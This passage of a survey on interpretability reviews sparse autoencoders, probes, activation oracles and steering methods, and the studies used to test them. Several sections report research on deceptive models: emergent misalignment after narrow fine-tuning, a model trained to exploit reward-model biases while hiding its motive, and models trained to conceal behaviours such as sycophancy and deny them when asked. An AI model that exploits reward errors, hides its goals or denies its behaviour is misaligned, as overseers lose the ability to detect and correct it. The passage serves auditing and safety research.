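Fine-tuning a language model can create the same ambiguity on a larger scale. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of examples also starts to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The training examples are consistent with both a narrow change in behaviour and a broad one.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) intervenes during training instead of after it. The method identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour, then penalises the model for strengthening them while it learns the task. Across six fine-tuning domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task. The fine-tuning data need no examples of good behaviour outside the task. But finding the features requires a way to recognise misaligned answers, so the method still uses supervision to select features, as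 SCR does.

The misalignment came back under prolonged fine-tuning, and there was evidence that it now operated through other features or layers. SHIFT's retraining step did not have this problem, but it adjusted only a linear probe for one pass over the data and left the language model fixed. A model that can change all its layers has many more ways to relearn a cue.

Simpler remedies are also strong competitors here. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared five defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. One steered the activations with an "evil" persona vector during training, and another mixed in examples from a general instruction dataset. The best results overall came from mixing in examples chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. These examples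 show the model how to behave outside the narrow domain, information that the biased biographies lacked. Adding such data may work better than editing the model's internals, so the case for methods like SHIFT is strongest when no such data exist.

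## Finding concepts nobody has named

A direction fitted to labels can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Someone who marks posts as "baseball", for example, already has the concept of baseball. An SAE is trained without labels, so it may learn a direction for a concept before anyone has named it. This is the strongest argument for unsupervised methods, because collecting more labels of the usual kind doesn't remove the limit.

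The claim is that a method could find concepts nobody has named. Showing that SAEs do is harder, because researchers usually grade a method by comparing its output with labels, and unnamed concepts don't have any.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs may be worse than simple baselines at tasks that take a concept as input, but still be powerful tools for tasks that produce concepts as output. Detection and steering are tasks of the first kind, because the user names a concept ("does this text mention dogs?") and the method acts on it. In the second kind, the user specifies a property, such as predicting which headlines people click, and the method returns concepts that have it.

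They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have given it as the answer beforehand. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about carrots and ended in "grab it", and the second ended in "rabbit". As soon as the model had finished the first line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The model had apparently planned its rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions on the features confirmed this. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to test for that word at the end of the first line.

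The distinction fits the negative results well, since AxBench, the 113 probing tasks and the harmful-intent classifier all specify the concept in advance. Peng and colleagues attribute the SAEs' losses on these tasks partly to information missing from the SAEs' reconstructions, and partly to language models' training to follow instructions, which makes prompting an effective way to get a requested concept into a reply.

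But much of the detection gap in AxBench seems to have come from poor latent names, so lost information can't be the whole explanation. Discovery depends on names too. If a latent for surprise gets the name "animals", the researcher ends up with a false hypothesis about animals.

Peng and colleagues reply that a researcher can catch this kind of mistake. Once a concept has a name, a person or a language model can label the data for it directly, without the latent. If headlines about animals don't get more clicks, the hypothesis fails. An unreliable latent therefore leads to some wasted hypotheses in discovery, whereas in detection and steering its errors directly affect the result.

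The distinction is less useful for predicting which method will perform best. A probe for a chosen concept cannot propose concepts, but other baselines can, as logistic regression did when it exposed the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT texts. Peng and colleagues themselves note growing evidence that SAEs can compete on known concepts, and they don't claim that the two categories settle every case.

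### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents the best-developed test of SAEs on an output task. Its method, HypotheSAEs, takes texts with an outcome attached to each, such as headlines and their clicks, and describes what predicts the outcome.

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text (1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model), and train an SAE on the embeddings.
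2. Predict the outcome y from the matrix Z of latent values with a regression that penalises the size of its weights w:

(1/N) ‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. Adjust λ until the desired number of latents remains.

3. Have a language model name each remaining latent from ten high and ten low texts. Repeat this several times, and keep the description that best separates 100 other high texts from 100 other low ones.
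4. Have a language model mark held-out texts for the described concept, and test whether the marks predict the outcome.

Movva and colleagues justify the third step with a bound. Let Z now be 1 when a latent is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the named concept, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The separation score is the difference that the concept makes to the average outcome:

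S(Ẑ) = | E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0] |

S(Z) is the same quantity for the latent. The bound is

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

where precision and recall measure how well the name and the latent agree. Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 70% of their comparisons and the others win 50%, so S(Z) is 0.2. If the latent and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines and the lower of precision and recall is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. The named concept must then have a separation of at least 0.095. At a precision of 0.7 the right-hand side is 0.316, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

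The fidelity check in step three is also less strict than the bound requires. It draws both its high and low texts from those that activate the latent at least slightly, so it can't penalise a name that also fits many texts that don't activate the latent. The held-out test in step four can penalise such a name because it uses only the name.

Movva and colleagues used three real datasets. One contained headlines from Upworthy, a news site that had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article, and the task was to predict which of two got more clicks. It had about 8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 for the final test. The other datasets were Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Of the 60 hypotheses that HypotheSAEs produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three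 baselines. The baselines included recent methods that use language models to propose the concepts, and HypotheSAEs was more than ten times faster and cheaper than those methods. It found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer.

The HypotheSAEs paper also includes a test with known answers. It assigns a positive outcome to Wikipedia articles or congressional bills that cover any topic from a set of five or fifteen frequent ones, then checks whether each method can recover those topics. HypotheSAEs beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1.

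HypotheSAEs uses many labels, but they record outcomes such as clicks, star ratings and political parties. Nobody had labelled headlines as surprising before the method proposed surprise as a concept. In step three, a language model does label texts for the concept, but those labels only help to word a hypothesis that already came from the latent. The argument about supervised learning therefore applies to predicting clicks, which any learner with the same 8,800 pairs could attempt, but much less to the list of concepts. The baselines had the same outcome labels and found about half as many significant concepts at best. Peng and colleagues report that interpreting entries of the raw embedding instead of SAE latents also gave worse hypotheses. Another useful control would be an SAE with frozen random directions, which did surprisingly well under labelled selection in Korznikov and colleagues'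 experiments.

These discoveries are about headlines and speeches. They show that the SAE divided the embeddings into parts that people can describe, but the aim was not to learn how OpenAI's embedding model works. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses the procedure to study language models by comparing their replies. It reports that xAI's Grok-4 asked users for more context far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5 did. It also reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced tables and malformed characters more often than a Qwen model did, and an auditor would be unlikely to put malformed characters on a list of concepts to test.

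### Hiding the answer from the investigator

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a secret property, and a second group investigates the model without being told what the property is or given any labels for it. Because the first group knows the property, it can grade the second group's findings.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score replies during training, even by exploiting their errors. The training data described invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and the model learned to exploit these biases while concealing why. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model and for its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and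 all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The game shows that people can find a hidden objective with these tools and this access. It can't show how much the SAEs contributed, because every team that had the weights also had training documents that described the biases. Four teams are also too few to compare methods.

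*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. It contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. The agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and its success rate measures how useful the tools are. The agent did best with tools that questioned the model indirectly, by having another language model write many varied prompts. These tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools could also help, but not as much.

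Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but still didn't improve the agent's success. An accurately named latent doesn't much help an investigator who can't pick it out of a long list or doesn't know what to try next. The agent's results may understate what a skilled person could do with the same tools. These results still weaken the inference that unsupervised interpretability can find an unknown concept because labels can't, since asking varied questions requires neither labels nor access to activations.

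### A retrieval agent

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether SAEs find anything that a search through stored activations would miss. They saved about 26 million activations from 3,900 general documents, each activation with the text around it, and gave a language model tools to search them. This agent, HARP, receives one activation a without the text that produced it, and works as follows.

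1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to a and read their texts.
2. Guess a theme that several of them share, such as music, and compute a direction u of length one from those activations.
3. Remove the part of a that lies along u, as amnesic probing does, to get a′.
4. Search again with a′. If the theme has gone, accept it and look for the next one. Otherwise, try a better direction.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a GemmaScope SAE and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They used congressional bills and Wikipedia passages from the datasets that Movva and colleagues used. Each method had to name five main concepts in a passage from its average activation in Gemma-2-9B. A language model judged how well these concepts covered the passage and, separately, how well they covered the topics that people had assigned to it.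 HARP covered about 1.9 times as much as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the activation oracle.

The concepts in this test are outputs, so the known/unknown distinction suggests that SAEs should win. But the conditions suited the SAE badly. GemmaScope was trained on single-token activations, but here it was applied to an average over a whole passage. Its answer also depended on published descriptions of its latents, which another model turned into a list of concepts. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, trained an SAE on embeddings of the documents they were studying.

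HARP's agent also got some help from its prompt, which lists sample concepts, including "Law and Crime", "Warfare" and "Castles", and instructs it to word its own in the same style. This is a mild form of hidden supervision through naming, and could improve the match with human-assigned topics. When HARP did badly on the bills, Balasubramanian and Feizi restored its performance by adding other legal documents to the store. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE would need retraining. However, they also changed the method in response to its test results, although the added documents did not overlap with the test passages.

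Anyone can find a passage's topics by reading it, without an interpretability method. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested HARP on less visible information, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide it. Twenty of the models each hint at a secret word without saying it. Two others assume that the user is male or female and adapt their answers without mentioning the assumption. The methods received the models' activations but not their replies.

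| Method | Secret word (%) | User's assumed gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 80 | 91 |
| HARP | 73 | 94 |
| SAE | 51 | 72 |

For the secret words, HARP ran a single search and took the most common theme as its guess. A guess counted as correct if it was closely related to the word, such as "music" for "song". The gender test was not a fully blind audit, because every method was given the attribute to look for. HARP generated 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender and fitted a direction to these 50 labelled examples. The SAE did no better than guessing without a filter that kept only latents with names relating to gender. HARP detected and steered towards AxBench concepts in much the same way, with a direction fitted to sentences it had generated, so its wins there come from ordinary supervised learning.

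The secret-word result is more damaging for SAEs because HARP had no examples of the word, did no training, and used far fewer activations than the SAE was trained on. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe an SAE as a lossy database that compresses a large set of activations and discards whatever doesn't fit. Their experiments show that a method that wins at discovering concepts should be compared with retrieval as well as with probes, but they don't show that an SAE is only a lossy database.

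### A protein model and its incomplete answer key

Biologists have named many concepts, but the list still has many gaps, so researchers can compare the two kinds of task within one model. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the model's activations for 84,074 unlabelled proteins and compared the best single latent for a known concept with a supervised probe.

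The probe had an F1 of 0.85 for helices, a common coiled shape, and the best single latent had 0.73. For strands, another common shape, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents reached about 97% of the ordinary probe's score, so the SAE had kept most of the information but spread it over several latents. This agrees with the results for language models.

The probe's score also depended heavily on how complete the labels were. When Jedryszek and colleagues graded the helix probe against SwissProt, a curated database that leaves most residues unannotated, its F1 was only 0.41. They then checked the apparent false positives against predicted structures, where software can classify every residue. About 90% of them were helices that SwissProt had not marked, compared with 36% of unannotated residues in general. When labels are incomplete, correct predictions can be scored as errors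 because nobody has recorded the answer, and this affects discoveries most.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) looked for such unrecorded concepts. They screened 141 latents with an intruder test. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four stretches of protein that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right at least half the time on 17 latents, where chance would be one in five. They used a separate prompt to generate a description of each latent, and turned the descriptions into testable predictions.

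According to one description, a latent marks the histidine (an amino acid) in HRD, a three-residue pattern in the active site of many kinases, which are a type of enzyme. SwissProt has no label for the pattern, but a program can find it in the sequences. Of the histidines on which the latent fired, 53% were in an HRD pattern, compared with about 0.5% of all histidines, a 114-fold enrichment (95% confidence interval 68 to 178). The latent detected nine of the 23 HRD patterns in the data.

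SwissProt doesn't label this pattern, so no probe trained on its labels would have targeted it. But biologists have known the pattern for a long time, and Jedryszek and Crook call the patterns they found well characterised. The latent therefore shows that an SAE can find a concept missing from a particular list of labels, which is a weaker result than finding one unknown to biologists. The describing model's input also included a hint, SwissProt's annotation of the neighbouring residue as the enzyme's active site.

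Jedryszek and Crook tested their judge on latents that simply detect one amino acid. It scored 0.17 in an early version that limited each answer to 16 tokens, and 0.97 when allowed 512. Without these easy cases, they would have mistaken a faulty test for uninterpretable latents. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids highlighted in the five stretches was slightly more accurate overall than the judge (0.363 against 0.343) and passed 16 of the same 17 latents. When the intruder had the same amino acid as the others, the judge did no better than guessing. The intruder test therefore largely measured whether a latent activates mainly on one amino acid, and gave little evidence about its biological role.

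Agreement between training runs was a poor guide to useful latents here, although it looked like a sensible way to choose image models without labels. Jedryszek and Crook scored each latent by how closely it matched a latent in two other SAEs trained from different random starts. Keeping only the well-matched latents left fewer to search, but it discarded four of the five latents with a specific functional role, including the HRD latent. Broad detectors of common amino acids matched across runs more often than the rarer, more interesting concepts did.

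### Scoring a discovery without an answer key

Once a concept has a description, a researcher can check whether the description predicts new data. HypotheSAEs does this with held-out headlines. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about which amino acid the latent prefers and a claim about its context, such as "at a zinc-binding site". All the amino-acid claims held up, as expected, because the describing model had seen the highlighted residues. The context claims held in 11 of 16 cases. To test these, they compared the latent's residues only with other residues of the same amino acid. Without this restriction, the HRD latent's enrichment would have been 4,516-fold instead of 114-fold, mostly because the latent fires only on histidines.

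A description must be tested on data that was not used to produce it. The verdicts did not change when Jedryszek and Crook removed the proteins that the describing model had seen. When they also removed every other protein that could have supplied an example, the HRD latent had only two residues left, which was too few for a test, and neither was in the pattern. Naming a rare concept can use up most of the examples needed to confirm it.

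A concept can also predict an outcome only because it is correlated with something else. For example, surprise might predict clicks only because surprising headlines tend to be about animals. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs by letting the researcher list variables such as topic and select latents that predict the outcome after accounting for them. The method therefore still depends partly on what the researcher thinks of in advance, which discovery was meant to avoid. Upworthy's random assignment of headlines guards better against differences between readers or articles, but two headlines for the same article can still differ in several ways at once.

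As with latent selection, a large dictionary will contain some latents that predict any outcome by luck. If 60 worthless hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing a test, three will pass on average. Chance therefore can't explain the 45 that passed for HypotheSAEs, but it would matter if a researcher tested thousands of latents and reported only the best. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends testing on the same scale as the search. It treats training an SAE on an outside corpus as generating the hypotheses, so every latent is a hypothesis that existed before anyone looked at the new data.

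With the full list of hypotheses fixed, a researcher can control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. In the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

and reports the first k findings. If the tests are independent, the false-discovery rate is then at most q. With 1,000 latents and q = 0.1, reporting 20 findings requires the twentieth p-value to be no more than 0.002, and about two of the 20 may be false. The procedure counts only the tests that the researcher declares. Jedryszek and Crook disclose that they chose their range of latents after an earlier design had found no benefit from agreement between runs, and no correction applied to the final 141 latents would account for that choice.

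None of these tests shows that the model uses the concept. To show that, researchers have to intervene on it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". In the Boltz-1 experiments, a probe direction for strands identified them in new proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it to the activations at any of 13 layers never raised the share of strands by more than 0.003 at the standard strength. Directions for helices and for coil (the remaining, irregular parts of a protein) did change the predicted structure, by 0.039 and 0.061 at the final layer. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that Boltz-1 carries information about strands in a separate representation of pairs of residues, which their edits did not reach. They have not yet intervened on the HRD latent or the others that Jedryszek and Crook found, so we don't know whether Boltz-1 relies on those latents.

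Experts can judge whether a finding is new and worth pursuing, which no statistical test can. Movva and colleagues compared their results with earlier detailed studies of the headlines and the speeches, and found hypotheses those studies had missed. People also rated the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs as more helpful than those from the baselines. But experts are most reliable on concepts they already know. Biologists could recognise the HRD pattern at once because they had known it for years. Jedryszek and Crook expect that confirming a pattern no biologist recognises may take laboratory experiments.

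## Testing on concepts held out of training

Discoveries are hard to grade because nobody has labels for them yet. Researchers can still test a method on concepts that are new to it by choosing labeled concepts and withholding their labels from the method.

1. Divide a list of labelled concepts into two groups.
2. Let the method train and tune on the first group, with as many labels as it likes.
3. Name or describe each concept in the second group, and have the method detect it, steer towards it or answer questions about it.
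4. Use the second group's labels only to compute the score.

This is easier than a blind audit, because the method receives the name of the concept.

### What a test can hold out

The toy baseball probe has the direction (4, −1). We could test it on new baseball posts (held-out examples), on posts about teams that no training post mentioned (held-out entities), or on newspaper reports instead of forum posts (held-out contexts). Passing these tests would rule out various ways of memorising the training posts. But all three test only whether the probe can detect texts about baseball, and it has no direction for finding posts about a different concept, such as stadium snacks.

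Suppose a second method learns a rule that turns descriptions into directions. It describes a concept by two numbers, one for sport and one for food, so baseball is (1, 0) and cooking is (0, 1). Labelled posts give it the directions (4, −1) for baseball and (−2, 3) for cooking. A linear rule then gives the description (s, f) the direction

s·(4, −1) + f·(−2, 3)

Nobody has labelled posts for stadium snacks, but the rule maps the concept's description, (½, ½), to the direction (1, 1). On this direction, the two baseball posts score 7, the cooking post 5 and the law post 3. If a post about stadium snacks has the activation (5, 4), it scores 9 and the rule works for the new concept. If its activation is (0, 1), it scores 1 and the rule fails. Only this last test depends on how the model arranges different concepts relative to one another.

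### New cities, familiar attributes

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that holds out entities and contexts but not concepts. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. The Entity split uses half of the cities for training and a quarter for testing, with the same sentence templates in both. The Context split divides the templates in the same way and keeps the cities the same. Every attribute in the test also appears in training.

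The task is the kind of edit Korznikov and colleagues used to compare trained and random dictionaries. When Llama2-7B completes "Paris is in the continent of", a method has to replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's, so that the model answers "Asia", without changing other attributes such as language. The score averages the share of edits that change the chosen attribute as intended and the share that leave the other attributes unchanged.

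Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to make the edit. With a single direction u of length one, it computes

h_new = h_Paris + ((h_Tokyo − h_Paris)·u) u

For h_Paris = (4, 3), h_Tokyo = (1, 5) and u = (1, 0), the result is (1, 3). Training adjusts u, or several such directions, until the model answers "Asia". Huang and colleagues' multi-task version, MDAS, also adjusts these directions to keep the model's other answers the same.

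| Method | New entities (%) | New contexts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Huang and colleagues list the SAE as unsupervised but selected its latents with a classifier trained on attribute labels. MDAS trains directly on the two quantities that make up the score, so its win is what we would expect from supervised learning.

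We learn more about Llama2-7B from MDAS's failures. MDAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, even though it was trained to do so. All five supervised methods failed on these same pairs, despite having different objectives. On the Entity split, MDAS's features from the earliest layers also failed on new cities, which shows that they fit only the cities used in training.

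DAS could not be used in a version of this test with held-out attributes. To find a direction for time zones, it needs examples of the answers the model should give after a time-zone edit.

### A network that writes steering vectors

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs parameters for another model. This one takes a description of a concept and outputs a steering vector, so it can handle concepts that were not in its training data.

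1. The hypernetwork, a trainable copy of Gemma-2 with the later layers removed, reads a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax".
2. In the best version, extra attention modules also let it read the activations that the user's instruction produces in the model to be steered.
3. A small network converts its final activation into a vector Δ.
4. The original Gemma, whose weights stay fixed, continues from h + Δ. Training makes AxBench's reply containing the concept more probable.

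The training data covered about 16,000 AxBench concepts with 72 instructions each, or over 1.1 million examples. Sun and colleagues tested the hypernetwork on 500 of these concepts and on 500 unseen ones, using new instructions for both.

| Steering score | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1, trained on each concept | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
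| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and instruction text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

HyperSteer's scores on the later AxBench leaderboard are for concepts seen in training. Its best version matches prompting on those concepts, but on unseen ones it gets about 80% of prompting's score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. It still beats ReFT-r1, which had labelled examples of every concept it was tested on. However, this version of HyperSteer computes a new vector for each instruction, while ReFT-r1 uses the same vector for every instruction. The description-only version is a fairer comparison. On unseen concepts, it equals ReFT-r1 on the larger model and does clearly worse on the smaller one.

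Sun and colleagues also varied the number of training concepts from 10 to about 16,000. Each tenfold increase raised scores on unseen concepts by about the same amount.

### Near-copies and descriptions

The rising curve could mean that the hypernetwork was learning a general rule, or that more of the unseen concepts had a near-copy in training. Suppose each training concept has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a near-copy of a given unseen concept. About 2% of unseen concepts would then have a near-copy among 100 training concepts, 18% among 1,000, and 96% among 16,000. This is a concern for AxBench because its concepts are descriptions of SAE latents, and several latents often share one concept.

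A simple control is to steer with the vector of the most similar training concept. If the hypernetwork does no better than this, it may only be looking up similar concepts from training. Researchers could also remove a whole topic from training, such as every concept related to sport, and then test on baseball.

When Sun and colleagues started the hypernetwork from random weights, so that it knew no language at first, its score on unseen concepts fell only from 0.623 to 0.582. The test covered only ten concepts, but it suggests that the hypernetwork learned most of what it needed for the new concepts from the training descriptions. That would be easier if the new descriptions closely resembled the old ones.

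The description might also act as a label, even though it isn't attached to any example, because a language model given the word "baseball" can write as many labelled examples as needed. AxBench got its training data this way, so ReFT-r1 also needs only a description and a model to write the examples. The right control is therefore to give every method being compared the same description, including methods that never use activations. Prompting is one such method, and it beat HyperSteer on unseen concepts for both models.

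### Models that answer questions about activations

Other trained readers produce answers in words. In LatentQA, a language model writes questions and answers about a prompt, and a second model learns to answer the questions from the activations the prompt produces. Barez and colleagues describe this as supervised learning and list the generality of what the second model learns as an open problem.

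Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a broader mixture of tasks. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small LoRA correction. To show it an activation v, they add v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Scaling by ‖h‖ gives every inserted activation a suitable size. The oracle then reads a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and writes an answer. Its training set had about a million examples:

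- 64,000 questions about system prompts, the instructions that set an assistant's role or tone
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven labelled datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, truth and verb tense
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation, which need no annotation

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. It identified a secret word in 21% of cases and a hidden instruction in 59%, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In two of three such tests, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues used validation prompts to choose the better of two questions for each test, which uses at most one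 bit of label information.

Having more labels doesn't fully explain this success. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture that was 60% word-prediction exercises did better on most tests than one made entirely of supervised questions.

### Reading or guessing?

An oracle is a capable language model, so it could answer by reconstructing the text from the activation or by drawing on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on readers trained with LatentQA.

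For the first, they compared the reader with an ordinary model that saw only the text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, both averaged 0.64 with Llama. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68 and the reader 0.61. A model that answered using text reconstructed from the activations also did about as well as the reader. Good scores on these questions therefore cannot show that a reader has found anything beyond the input.

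For the second, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people that included their tastes, then gave the reader activations from prompts that did not state those tastes. The reader's accuracy was zero on all six attributes. They then trained the reader on the invented facts too. In a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, its average accuracy was 0.24 when the model under study had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. A reader that relied on the activations should have done much worse when the model had not learned the facts, so this one was evidently drawing on its own training.

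Karvonen and colleagues' broader training helped somewhat. On a similar test with real foods and sports assigned at random to fictional people, their oracles for open models reached about 14% accuracy, compared with 5% without training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracles could not read the answers from the text. The fine-tuned models themselves gave the right answer over 80% of the time when asked an open-ended question. There were too few examples of each answer to train a probe for comparison.

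Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, used a stricter control that kept the text the same and changed the model's situation. A model worked on a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, and the oracle read activations from identical words in both versions. In 53 of 54 cases, it gave the same answer about whether information was missing. They also tested the oracle without activations on facts that Chinese models conceal, and its answers were as good as or better than those it gave with activations. The oracle came from the same family of models and had already learned the facts.

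In Jakkli and colleagues' test for sycophancy, where a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, the oracle's best AUROC was 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, though they scored it on its own training data. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute such weak results largely to oracles that answer "no" to almost everything. In their own sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 but its AUROC was 0.83. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues' 0.60 was also an AUROC.

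Bauer and colleagues improved the training questions and supplied activations from more layers. Their oracles improved significantly on a new benchmark that included the same-text control. When they trained oracles specifically for narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. One oracle that answers many questions may still be more convenient than a separate probe for each. They also trained a text-only version early on and found similar performance, but they don't consider that result strong evidence.

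### When exposure makes a reader worse

Near-copies usually make a test too easy, but training on a concept can also make a reader worse at finding it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to use a secret word such as "leaf" without saying it, then trained oracles on activations from those models and from the original model. Where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model named the word exactly in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

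A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached it. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped to choose between answers. When researchers run held-out tests, they therefore need to state whether a concept was absent from the training answers, the training activations or both.

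Natural language autoencoders do not use question-and-answer labels. One model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). No concept is labelled, but the objective rewards descriptions that identify the activation, whether or not each claim is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used such descriptions to pick out the true account of a conversation. This method picked the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions that contained one, two or four false claims. Longer training does not reliably help, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*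 that it could lower performance on some auditing tasks.

### Understanding, or supervised learning with more concepts?

Success on unseen concepts can look like ordinary supervised learning with concepts as the examples instead of posts. HyperSteer learns from pairs of descriptions and replies, so a new description is just another input. The unseen concepts come from the same list as the training concepts, with replies in the same style. Another flexible learner trained on 16,000 labelled concepts might do equally well, which is the argument's second premise again. The result also doesn't show how Gemma represents baseball, because the rule for producing vectors is spread across the weights of another large network. Karvonen and colleagues accept a similar limitation, and write that their oracles trade mechanistic understanding for a simpler interface.

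The case for calling this understanding is that such a rule could work only if the model's concepts were arranged systematically. The toy rule found stadium snacks because their direction in the model lay between those for baseball and cooking. If the directions were arbitrary, labels for 16,000 concepts would not help with the next one. Success on a truly new concept is therefore evidence about the model that separate probes cannot provide. It also weakens the argument's third premise, because the result depends on what the model is like. We also often judge whether people understand a language by how they handle new sentences, without requiring them to state its grammar.

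The second case is persuasive as a claim about how useful directions are arranged. Sun and colleagues trained a description-only hypernetwork to reproduce ReFT-r1's vectors. On unseen concepts, its vectors steered about as well as those from a hypernetwork trained on replies (0.375 against 0.340), so descriptions help predict which vectors will work. But vectors like ReFT-r1's can steer without matching the change that a prompt makes inside the model, so a rule for predicting them need not describe the model's own mechanism.

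Researchers could replace the hypernetwork with a linear map from descriptions to directions, which would make the rule easier to inspect, and measure how much of the score on unseen concepts remains. They could also use a trained reader to predict how an edit will affect the model, for a concept outside the reader's training, and then make the edit to test the prediction.
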